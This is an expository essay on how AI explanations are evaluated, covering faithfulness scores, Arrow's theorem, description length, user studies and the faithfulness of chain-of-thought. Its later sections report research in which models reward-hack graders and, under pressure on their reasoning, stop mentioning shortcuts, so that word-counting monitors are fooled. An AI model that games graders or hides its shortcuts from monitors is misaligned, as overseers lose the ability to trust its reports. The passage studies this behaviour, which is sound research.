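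Physicists accept both formulations because they can translate one into the other. A similar translation would help with neural networks. Makou and colleagues came close when they showed that circuits found for one kind of input worked on the rest. Nobody has done the same for Mahale's early-layer and late-layer circuits, and their nearly unrelated behaviour suggests that a translation between them may not be possible.

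## What explainability scores measure and why they do not combine into one number

When several explanations fit the same model, researchers want a score to identify the best one. They have no correct explanation to compare against, so they test for properties a good explanation should have. For example, if a list of important words contains what the model relied on, deleting those words should change the output. Researchers have devised many such tests, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three well-known ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

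### Deleting inputs and keeping them

All three try to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Let $s(x)$ be a number the model computes for an input $x$, such as the probability of the class it chose or, in a language model, of a particular next token. Suppose an explanation names a set $R$ of words or other inputs as important. Comprehensiveness is how far $s$ falls when someone deletes $R$, and sufficiency is how far it falls when they keep only $R$:

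$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x_R).$$

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. An explanation that includes the entire input gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and usually scores well on comprehensiveness too, so only explanations of the same length can be compared fairly. Some researchers therefore average the scores over several lengths, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

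With an attribution method's scores, one can also delete inputs one after another, starting with the most important. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall along the way,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus k})\big],$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ lacks the $k$ highest-scoring inputs. A good ranking makes the output fall early, which makes the average large.

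Infidelity uses the attribution numbers $\phi$ themselves. It treats them as a prediction of how far the output will fall after a change $I$ to the input, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

### Three correct answers about one function

Suppose a bank's model computes an applicant's risk as $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has too much debt and $x_2$ is 1 if she has missed payments. Both are 0 for the baseline, a typical approved applicant. An applicant with both problems has the input $(1,1)$ and a risk of 1. How important was each problem?

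If we delete either input by resetting it to 0, the risk is still $\max(1,0)=1$. Nothing changes, so each input scores 0.

Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, give another result. We start from the baseline, add the inputs one at a time, record how much each raises the output, and average each input's increases over all possible orders. Whichever problem is added first raises the risk from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input gets 0.5.

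A sufficiency test gives yet another answer, that debt alone fully explains the risk, and so do missed payments alone.

All three are correct answers to different questions. Deletion shows what would happen if the applicant solved one of her problems, and sufficiency shows what would happen to someone who had only one of them. The Shapley values divide the total increase in risk between the two problems. The model is a single line of arithmetic and is fully understood, so the disagreement isn't caused by opacity.

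Infidelity also can't show which set of scores is better, because the ranking depends on which inputs the tester resets. Resetting one input at a time leaves the risk unchanged, as the scores $(0,0)$ predict, while the Shapley values are off by 0.5 each time. Resetting both at once lowers the risk by 1, which the Shapley values predict exactly and the zeros miss by 1.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a slightly larger example, a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Deleting the inputs singly lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, each of which wins on a different test:

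| Scores given to the four inputs | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row matches the effect of deleting each input on its own, so its infidelity is 0. But its sufficiency is poor because inputs 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. For the same reason, deleting inputs 3 and 4 lowers the output more than deleting any other pair, so the explanation in the bottom row scores best on comprehensiveness.

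Each score here is exact, so measurement error cannot explain why they differ. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of important inputs could mean that the output depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that changing them will have effects of a certain size. Someone who thinks only the model's internal computation matters could reject all of these tests. They would then need to decide what an explanation of the internals means, and the conflicting circuits for GPT-2 suggest that this is no easier.

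### Inputs the model has never seen

Most networks can't run with part of their input missing, so anyone who deletes a part has to replace it with something else. Setting a patient's body mass index to zero describes a person who cannot exist. Blacking out part of a photograph leaves a sharp-edged black patch that rarely appears in real photographs. Training adjusts a model's outputs on real data and does little to constrain them on other inputs. So when the output falls after a deletion, it may be because the missing part mattered or because the altered input is strange, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

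What a deletion test puts in place of an input can also decide which explanation scores best. For the model $f=x_1+3x_2$ at the input $(10,1)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 10 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3, so $x_1$ looks more important. But adding a little random noise to $x_2$ moves the output three times as far as adding the same noise to $x_1$, which makes $x_2$ look more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models. Methods that multiply each input's slope by its value get the best deletion scores when zeros are the replacement, while methods that use the slope alone do best with added noise.

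Picard and colleagues found the same instability with a standard image classifier. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed considerably depending on whether they replaced pixels with noise, a constant colour, a local average or something else. A researcher could therefore choose a replacement that favours a particular method. Attribution methods that work by covering parts of an image have a related problem. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that the attributions shift when researchers change the settings for what they cover.

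The reverse test starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. Its rankings barely changed across 11 kinds of replacement, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike the training data. The test may mostly measure how quickly a method makes an unfamiliar image look more like the training data. The classifier also confidently assigned most of the "empty" images to some class, so it did not treat them as empty.

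A more natural replacement makes the altered input less strange but tends to remove less information. For example, software that fills a hole in a photograph from its surroundings may restore what the researcher wanted to delete. Picard and colleagues found this trade-off in every replacement they tested. Their own solution is to fill the hole with an image generated to produce almost no activity in one of the network's last layers. This improved the trade-off but ties the test to the network under study. Another option is to delete the inputs from the training data and retrain, so that the model has been trained on inputs with gaps, but this produces a different model from the one researchers wanted to explain.

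Rawal and colleagues warn that developers can also use strange inputs to hide discrimination. They tested scores on models that used race or gender only when the input was realistic. A good score should rate the explanation that names race or gender as the better one. In ten trials, a score based on perturbing the supposedly important features failed this test three times, and one based on perturbing the supposedly unimportant features failed it seven times.

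Their alternative, AXE, uses real cases instead of creating new inputs. It finds the cases most similar to the one in question on the few features named in an explanation, then checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for that case. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in every trial. But it can't show which of the two identical thermometers a model uses, because both would give the same neighbours.

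Some scores do not reliably separate explanations from random guesses. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examines a test that crops an image to the smallest rectangle containing the pixels an attribution method ranks highest, then checks whether the classifier still gives the same answer. For all but one classifier, the test did not clearly separate real attribution methods from randomly chosen pixels. One likely reason is that random pixels are spread across the image, so the smallest rectangle around them covers nearly all of it.

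### Stability and simplicity

An explanation that changes completely after a trivial change to the input is hard to rely on. A common way to measure this is to look for the nearby input $x'$ at which the explanation $e$ changes most relative to the change in the input:

$$\max_{x'\,\text{near}\,x}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Low values count as stable. But an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score whatever the model does, and an accurate explanation has to change where the model's behavior changes. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the bank's model can take fractional values, and the explanation is the slope of the output with respect to each input. At $(1.01,\,1)$ only debt affects the risk, and at $(1,\,1.01)$ only missed payments do. The inputs are about 0.014 apart and the explanations about 1.4 apart, so the ratio is 100 even though both explanations are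 exactly right.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a related fragility index, the share of supposedly irrelevant inputs whose perturbation changes the prediction or the explanation by more than a set amount. At $(1,1)$, deletion marks both of the bank's inputs as irrelevant. Resetting debt to 0 doesn't change the risk, but deleting missed payments now lowers the risk by 1, so the explanation changes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Resetting missed payments instead also changes the explanation. The index therefore takes its worst possible value, even though the explanation was correct each time.

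*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) defines "stability" differently, by how much explanations of the same prediction can differ. For example, some methods estimate Shapley values from a random sample of input combinations, so they give a different answer on each run. A larger sample makes the answer more stable, but it doesn't make Shapley values the right explanation for someone who wants to know what would happen if she paid off her debt.

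*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that there are several ways to measure simplicity, and that they can rank explanations differently. The measures include the number of things an explanation mentions, the amount of information needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. For example, an explanation that cites one feature of a protein model mentions fewer things than one that cites three amino acids, but it may take a paragraph to describe the feature and only a line to name the amino acids. An empty explanation is the simplest by every measure, so simplicity is only valuable in combination with other qualities.

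### Scores for sparse autoencoders

For a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually report how much of the variation in the model's activity $x$ the reconstruction $\hat x$ misses, and how many features are active at a time:

$$\text{reconstruction error}=\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},\qquad \text{sparsity}=\text{average number of } f_i(x)\neq 0,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activity and $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is. Low values are good for both, but they pull against each other, since an autoencoder that may use more features can copy the activity more closely. A setting in the training fixes the balance. Researchers often plot one score against the other for many settings, which avoids choosing a balance but only yields a winner if one method is better everywhere on the plot.

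Better scores on reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee features with clearer meanings. Suppose a protein model represents the amino acid glycine by a direction $g$, and adds another direction $c$ when the glycine belongs to collagen. An autoencoder with the features $g$ and $c$ needs both for a glycine in collagen. One with the features $g$ and $g+c$ reconstructs everything equally well but needs only one feature each time, so it is sparser. However, its "glycine" feature doesn't activate for any glycine in collagen, a problem researchers call feature absorption. Someone who used that feature to search for glycine would miss all of these cases and couldn't detect the problem from the scores.

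Another score checks whether the reconstruction preserves what the model does. Researchers run the language model with $\hat x$ in place of $x$ and measure its average prediction error $\hat\ell$. They compare this with the error $\ell$ of the untouched model and the error $\ell_0$ when they set the activity to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{\ell_0-\hat\ell}{\ell_0-\ell}.$$

Suppose the untouched model's error is 3.0, the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3.2, and replacing the layer's activity with zeros raises it to 13.0. The autoencoder has then recovered 98% of the loss. The score is this high mainly because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive. If replacing the activity with its average raises the error only to 5.0, the same autoencoder scores 90%. As with photographs, the score depends on what replaces the removed part.

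### The weights choose the winner

Each score has its own weakness, and averaging several scores does not reliably cancel those weaknesses out. Suppose a model has ten inputs. Explanation A includes seven of them and has a faithfulness of 0.9, while explanation B includes two and has a faithfulness of 0.7. If we score simplicity as the share of inputs an explanation leaves out, A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.8.

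With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. If faithfulness gets a weight of 0.9 and simplicity 0.1, A scores higher, 0.84 to 0.71. A overtakes B when the weight on faithfulness passes about 0.71, and we can't determine the right weight by studying the model or the explanations. A doctor with two minutes to decide and an engineer looking for a bug could reasonably choose weights on different sides of 0.71.

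Agreeing on equal weights wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the model has 100 inputs, 90 of which neither explanation mentions because they are nearly always zero. Counting these inputs too gives A a simplicity of 0.93 and B 0.98. The explanations haven't changed and B is still simpler, but with equal weights A now scores higher, by about 0.92 to 0.84. Equal weights only mean something once people have agreed how much simplicity is worth one unit of faithfulness.

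Stradiotti and colleagues avoid weights by requiring an explanation to pass every test. In their experiments with simulated judgments, a good explanation must be faithful, stable and plausible (it seems right to its reader). This makes sense if a serious failure on any one test makes an explanation useless, but it replaces the weights with cut-offs. They chose to fail the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% of explanations, and report that other cut-offs led to similar conclusions about their method. Because these cut-offs are percentages, whether an explanation passes also depends on which others are in the batch.

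### Kuhn's values and Arrow's theorem

Philosophers of science have found the same problem in how scientists choose between theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn lists five properties that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He thinks scientists are right to share these values, but he argues that the values don't settle which theory to choose, because each is imprecise and they conflict with one another.

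His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to account for the general pattern of the planets' motions, while Ptolemy needed two. But predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system, so Copernicus's was simpler in only one sense. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and water pumps by a stationary Earth. A theory can also be more accurate than its rival about some facts and less accurate about others. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Two chemists could rationally disagree about which of these successes mattered more.

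Splitting each value into exact ones, such as the number of circles and the hours of calculation, would remove the imprecision. But Okasha (2011) observes in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that this makes the weighting harder, because there are more values to weigh. Faithfulness has the same problem now that researchers have split it into comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity and more.

Kuhn's difficulty is that there are too many reasonable ways to combine the values. Okasha asks whether there might be none, and uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. He treats each value as a voter who ranks the theories. Suppose we do the same with three explanations, P, Q and R:

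| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | P | Q | R |
| Stability | Q | R | P |
| Simplicity | R | P | Q |

Suppose three explanations, P, Q and R, are compared on faithfulness, simplicity and stability. P beats Q on faithfulness and simplicity, Q beats R on faithfulness and stability, and R beats P on stability and simplicity. If the majority of criteria decides each comparison, every explanation loses to one of the others, so none is best.

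Arrow showed that the fault doesn't lie only with majority voting. He considered any rule that turns several rankings into one overall ranking, and set four conditions, which for explanations would be:

- The rule gives an answer however the criteria rank the explanations.
- If one explanation beats another on every criterion, it also beats it overall.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- The overall order of two explanations depends only on how the criteria rank those two, not on how they rank any others.

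No rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more explanations to compare. For example, a pass mark set to fail the worst 10% of a batch breaks the fourth condition.

One of the ways out Okasha considers is to give up the ban on dictators and let accuracy decide, using the other values only to break ties. Applied to explanations, this rule would rank one with a faithfulness of 0.91 above one with 0.90, even if the first were a hundred times longer, and even if the difference were due to chance. It would also make a complete copy of the network its best explanation.

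Another way out is to drop the demand that the rule handle every possible set of rankings. Michael Morreau argues that some of these sets could never arise (Okasha, 2015, replies to him in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*). A theory's fit depends on the data but its simplicity does not, so a given list of theories has only one possible ranking by simplicity. If Morreau is right, this blocks Arrow's proof for such cases, but we can hold the simplicity ranking in the table fixed and still get the circle if the other two rankings turn out as shown. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether choosing a theory really has the form of a vote.

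Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, which is to use more information than rankings. Arrow's voters can say that they prefer one option to another but not by how much, and nobody can compare one voter's gain with another's loss. The theorem does not apply to a rule that uses numbers that can be meaningfully compared. Okasha notes that criteria such as scope and accuracy don't always need a common scale. If each has a true zero and no negative values, it makes sense to say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate.

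Explainability scores often fail to meet even this requirement. Comprehensiveness, for instance, can be negative, because deleting a misleading word may raise the probability of the model's answer. Where the scores are comparable, many rules for combining them become possible again, and we again face Kuhn's problem of choosing one.

### Fit and simplicity in bits

The best reply is that some values do have a natural common unit. Suppose you want to send a colleague a record of everything a model did on a set of inputs that she already has. You could send all the outputs, or you could send an explanation of the model plus a list of corrections for the cases that the explanation gets wrong. A simple explanation makes the message shorter, and so does an accurate one. The total length in bits, the zeros and ones of the message, is

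$$\text{total length}=|E|_B-\log_2 P(\text{outputs}\mid E).$$

Here $|E|_B$ is the length of the explanation $E$ for a reader with background knowledge $B$. The other term is the length of the corrections, which is small if the explanation gives the actual outputs a high probability. The sum of the two terms is the description length, and the best explanation minimizes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar balance, the logarithm of accuracy minus complexity, to define explanations that are hard to improve by small changes.

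To apply this to A and B, suppose the model answers yes or no about equally often, and that A correctly predicts 90% of its answers and B 70%. By information theory, the shortest list of errors takes about 0.47 bits per answer for A and 0.88 for B. Suppose also that A takes 500 bits to state and B only 60. For 1,000 answers, the total is 500 + 469 = 969 bits for A and 60 + 881 = 941 for B, so B is slightly better. For 10,000 answers, the total is about 5,190 bits for A and 8,870 for B, so A is far better. Nobody has to choose a weight for length against accuracy, because both are measured in bits. The longer explanation is better when there are enough answers for its accuracy to save more bits than its extra length adds.

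This also fits with one of Okasha's own examples. Bayesian statisticians rank hypotheses by multiplying how plausible each was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence. Taking the negative logarithm of that product gives

$$-\log_2 P(E)-\log_2 P(\text{outputs}\mid E),$$

which is the same formula if we give more plausible explanations shorter descriptions. Okasha points out that the Bayesian rule escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses actual probabilities rather than rankings.

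The weak point is $|E|_B$, because it replaces the choice of a weight with a choice of language and background knowledge. One of the proposed mechanisms for the permutation networks takes one line to state if the reader knows what a representation and a trace are, and several pages if she doesn't. Suppose A relies on terms that would take another 600 bits to define. For 2,000 answers, a reader who knows the terms needs about 1,440 bits for A and 1,820 for B, so she should prefer A. A reader who needs the definitions needs about 2,040 bits for A, so she should prefer B.

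Anything one programming language can express, another can express too, with the addition of a translation program whose length doesn't depend on the message. The choice of language therefore matters less as the data grow, and its effect becomes negligible for very large amounts of data. But an explanation that people can use is short, so the translation program could easily be longer than the explanation itself.

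With very large amounts of data, the score can also rank a copy of the network we wanted to explain above the explanation. A network with 8 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 million bits and reproduces its own answers without error. Explanation A makes errors at a steady rate, so after about 270 million answers the copy becomes the shorter description.

Description length therefore does combine two scores into one, given a particular set of outputs and reader. It does not measure stability. It also does not measure whether the reader can reason with the description, as the compressed table of the oracle's predictions showed.

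### When the score becomes the goal

An imperfect score can be useful as long as explanations that score well also tend to be good in other ways. According to Goodhart's law, this may stop being true once people aim for the score, as with counts of solved problems in mathematics. A school's exam results may be a fair guide to its teaching until the school teaches only for the exam. The results then rise but become a less reliable guide to the teaching.

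Tao gives two reasons why AI is particularly likely to cause this. He holds that generative models optimise for the appearance of a satisfactory output rather than for the property behind it, which makes them unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure. AI companies also have a financial incentive to produce achievements they can demonstrate and quote as a number. He is writing about mathematics, but both reasons apply to explanations too.

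*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in writing. One of its scores, visual fidelity, is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms when they are turned into questions. An explanation that makes two claims, one of them false, scores 0.5. If the model adds eight true remarks about the sky and the furniture, the score rises to 0.9, even though the false claim remains and is now harder to find.

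Hossain and colleagues added a score for whether an explanation mentions everything in the image relevant to the question. This detects explanations that leave out something crucial, but a model could still score well by mentioning as much as possible. Neither score tests whether the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. A model trained to raise both scores could learn to describe images thoroughly without revealing anything about how it reached its answers.

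Using many scores makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, a framework that combines ten faithfulness scores to train a system that produces explanations. This may well produce better explanations, but good results on those scores are then weaker evidence, because none of the ten is still an independent test. Even without training, a method can sometimes get a perfect score by definition. Rawal and colleagues note that one can define the perturbations in a common faithfulness score so that the score exactly reproduces a popular attribution method.

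### What the scores can measure

The bank's model shows what a score can do when its purpose is clear. American law requires a lender who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants see where they fell short.

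Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. For the applicant with too much debt and missed payments, this gives a good record of what the model used, since both factors get 0.5. Deleting one factor at a time would give both a score of 0 and might suggest that neither affected the decision. But the Shapley values are a poor guide to what she should do next. If the notice had room for only one reason, she could pay off her debt, reapply and be refused again. Finding out what would get her the loan requires testing changes to several factors at once.

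Even with a clear purpose, some choices stay open. The official interpretation allows lenders to compare an applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and the main reasons can differ between the two. Shanklin and colleagues ask which formula suits the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose, rather than expecting to find a single correct formula. They accept that these criteria may not settle every choice.

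A score can therefore measure a stated property for a stated purpose, such as how far a model's output falls when specific inputs change to specific other values, how much an explanation varies between runs, or how many bits it saves for a given reader. Other people can repeat these measurements and find mistakes in them. Nobody can measure explainability itself this way, because the term does not specify the question or who is asking it. An overall score has to fill in both, usually through weights that no one has justified.

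Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and practitioners. One said that "the definition of goodness" depends on the task, and another said that the hardest part was making sense of the score. The interface that Hossain and colleagues built shows three scores side by side, without adding them up, and lets people look up the evidence behind each. None of the three scores measures whether readers understand the model better afterwards. Finding that out requires testing readers.

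## Testing whether an explanation leaves anyone understanding more

De Regt and Dieks's criteria make a theory's intelligibility depend on who is using it. The same is probably true of explanations of models, so to find out whether an explanation gives understanding, researchers have to test the people it is meant for. A diagram of a circuit in a model might help an engineer find a bug but teach a biologist nothing about proteins. The test also has to match what the reader is supposed to understand. When grandmasters solved new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's play, the puzzles tested what they had learned about chess, not whether they knew how AlphaZero's network works.

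### Predicting what a model will do

To test whether people understand a model, researchers often measure simulatability, which is how well a person or a second model, given an explanation, can predict the first model's outputs on new inputs. Suppose a bank wants to know whether explanations help its staff understand the model that approves or rejects loans. A simple experiment has four steps:

1. Divide the staff into two groups at random.
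2. Show both groups the same past applications with the model's decisions, and show one group the explanations as well.
3. Take the explanations away and ask everyone to predict the model's decisions on new applications.
4. Compare how often each group is right.

The effect of the explanations is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanations}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanations}).$$

If people who saw the explanations predict 70% of the model's outputs correctly and people who didn't see them predict 62%, the explanations added 8 percentage points. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

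The third step matters because an explanation can reveal the model's decision. Anyone who reads "rejected because of missed payments" knows that the model rejected the application. The new applications should also include plenty that the model gets wrong. Otherwise, if the model is right 90% of the time, an experienced loan officer who knows nothing about the model can predict 90% of its decisions by deciding each application correctly herself.

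Two well-known older studies of this kind used much simpler models than today's. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) collected more than 2,100 predictions from people who tried to anticipate the output of models that classified film reviews or rows of a table. Each person made predictions before and after seeing explanations. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped, and each only in some of the tests. LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around a single case, helped with the tables. The other method, which compared each case with typical examples, helped people predict how the output would change if the input did. The participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped.

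*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. Those who saw a two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. A scientist who uses a model usually cares more about catching its mistakes than about predicting its next output, so a good simulatability score could be misleading.

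Many researchers now use a language model in place of human readers, because it is cheap and can read thousands of explanations. This measures how much information an explanation contains, but a model may use cues that no person would notice. Heidari and Mohseni give another reason to keep testing people. If AI systems are checked only by other AI systems, nobody can independently confirm that any of them is reliable.

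### Feeling that one understands

The ratings in Hase and Bansal's study failed because people mistake being familiar with something for being able to explain it, an error psychologists had already named the illusion of explanatory depth. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to write the explanation made many people notice their mistake.

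Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more about the world than they do. *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* summarises the three illusions they describe:

- Explanatory depth: scientists who use AI to model a phenomenon overestimate how well they understand it.
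- Exploratory breadth: they think they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- Objectivity: they think an AI tool has no standpoint, or includes all standpoints, when it carries those of its training data and developers.

A laboratory that relies on protein language models might begin to neglect questions that cannot be answered from a sequence, such as how an enzyme behaves in a crowded cell. The databases used to train these models also contain more proteins from the organisms that biologists chose to study.

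The evidence is strongest for explanatory depth. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon. The effect vanished when they were told that the scientists' explanation was secret. Having access to someone else's understanding seems to make people feel that they understand too, and an AI tool that is always available might well have the same effect.

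The other two illusions concern whole research communities and are harder to test. Researchers tend to study what their instruments can show, and biologists favoured certain organisms long before language models existed. Showing that AI makes this worse would require comparing the questions a field asks with and without it. In some cases, AI has widened the search. The knot network led mathematicians to connect two kinds of invariant that they had mostly studied separately.

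Using AI can reduce what people learn, but it doesn't always. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) reviews several studies with differing results. High-school students who practised mathematics with a general-purpose chatbot did better during practice than students without one, but worse on a later exam they took without help. Programmers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI scored lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI. But physics undergraduates with an AI tutor designed for their lessons scored higher straight afterwards than students in an active-learning class. The studies differ in too many ways to show why the tutor did better, but they show that performance with AI is a poor guide to what a person has learned.

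Shintani's own example of a good test question concerns molecules that bind to a target. Two sets of binding rates can predict the same amount bound once the system has settled. If molecules attach at rate $k_1$ and detach at rate $k_2$, and $L$ is their concentration, the share of targets occupied after time $t$ is

$$\frac{k_1L}{k_1L+k_2}\left(1-e^{-(k_1L+k_2)t}\right).$$

Multiplying both rates by ten leaves the fraction in front unchanged, so measurements at the end of the experiment come out the same for both sets of rates. But the system settles ten times faster with the larger rates, so an early measurement would differ. A researcher might read an AI's account of this model and feel that she understands it. Asking her when to take the next measurement is a much better test of her understanding than asking her how clear the account was.

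Shintani grades evidence of what a person can do on a scale from 0 to 3. A finished piece of work made with AI scores 0, because it may show nothing about the person. A person's report of their own understanding, or a rehearsed account, scores 1. Explaining the central reasoning in a structured test scores 2, and succeeding at a new task under controlled conditions scores 3. By this standard, the satisfaction ratings researchers often collect for explanations are weak evidence of understanding.

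### Explanations that models write about themselves

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness to the model, its plausibility to the reader, and its utility, which is whether it helps the reader achieve some goal. Plausibility and faithfulness differ most in the explanations that models write about their own answers. Models learn to write from human text and human ratings, which reward explanations for reading well but don't directly reward them for matching what the network computed.

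One way to test a model's explanation is to introduce a likely cause of its answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to that answer when it saw the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%, so the reasoning usually left out what had very probably decided the answer.

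Another test gave a very different figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that regularly says yes to both, and argues well for each answer, probably leans towards "yes" for a reason it doesn't give. This pattern appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

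The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The hint test covers only cases where something irrelevant changed the answer, and it measures how often the model's explanation mentions that influence. The pairs test measures how often one kind of bad influence occurs when no one has planted it, and it covers all pairs, including the many that a model can answer by ordinary reasoning. So there is no single rate at which models omit their reasons. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

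Training can make the omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run in which the content of a model's written reasoning affected its reward. The model sometimes took shortcuts, satisfying the automatic grader without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

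Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's output would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

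In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although the run was small and was not part of training any model that Google released. It is also a clear example of Goodhart's law, because the pressure made the reasoning look better but less informative.

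A model's reasoning can also become misleading even when training does not target what the reasoning says about shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to take shortcuts during training. In some experiments, researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. The models still took shortcuts, but wrote reasoning about solving the problem properly. The penalty probably preserved the original model's honest-sounding style while the rest of its behaviour changed.

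Written reasoning can still be useful to scientists even when it is unfaithful to how the model worked. If a model writes a correct argument for a theorem, people can learn from it why the theorem holds, but the argument doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. Unfaithful reasoning is harmful when someone treats it as a record of what the model did, for instance to decide whether to trust the next answer.

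### Usefulness, support and writing

Instead of asking a model to explain itself, researchers can train a separate network to describe its activations in words. A natural language autoencoder does this with two networks. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and makes a guess $\hat h(z)$ at the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer with

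$$-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2,$$

so it learns to write texts from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Nobody has to label the individual texts as right or wrong in this stage of training.

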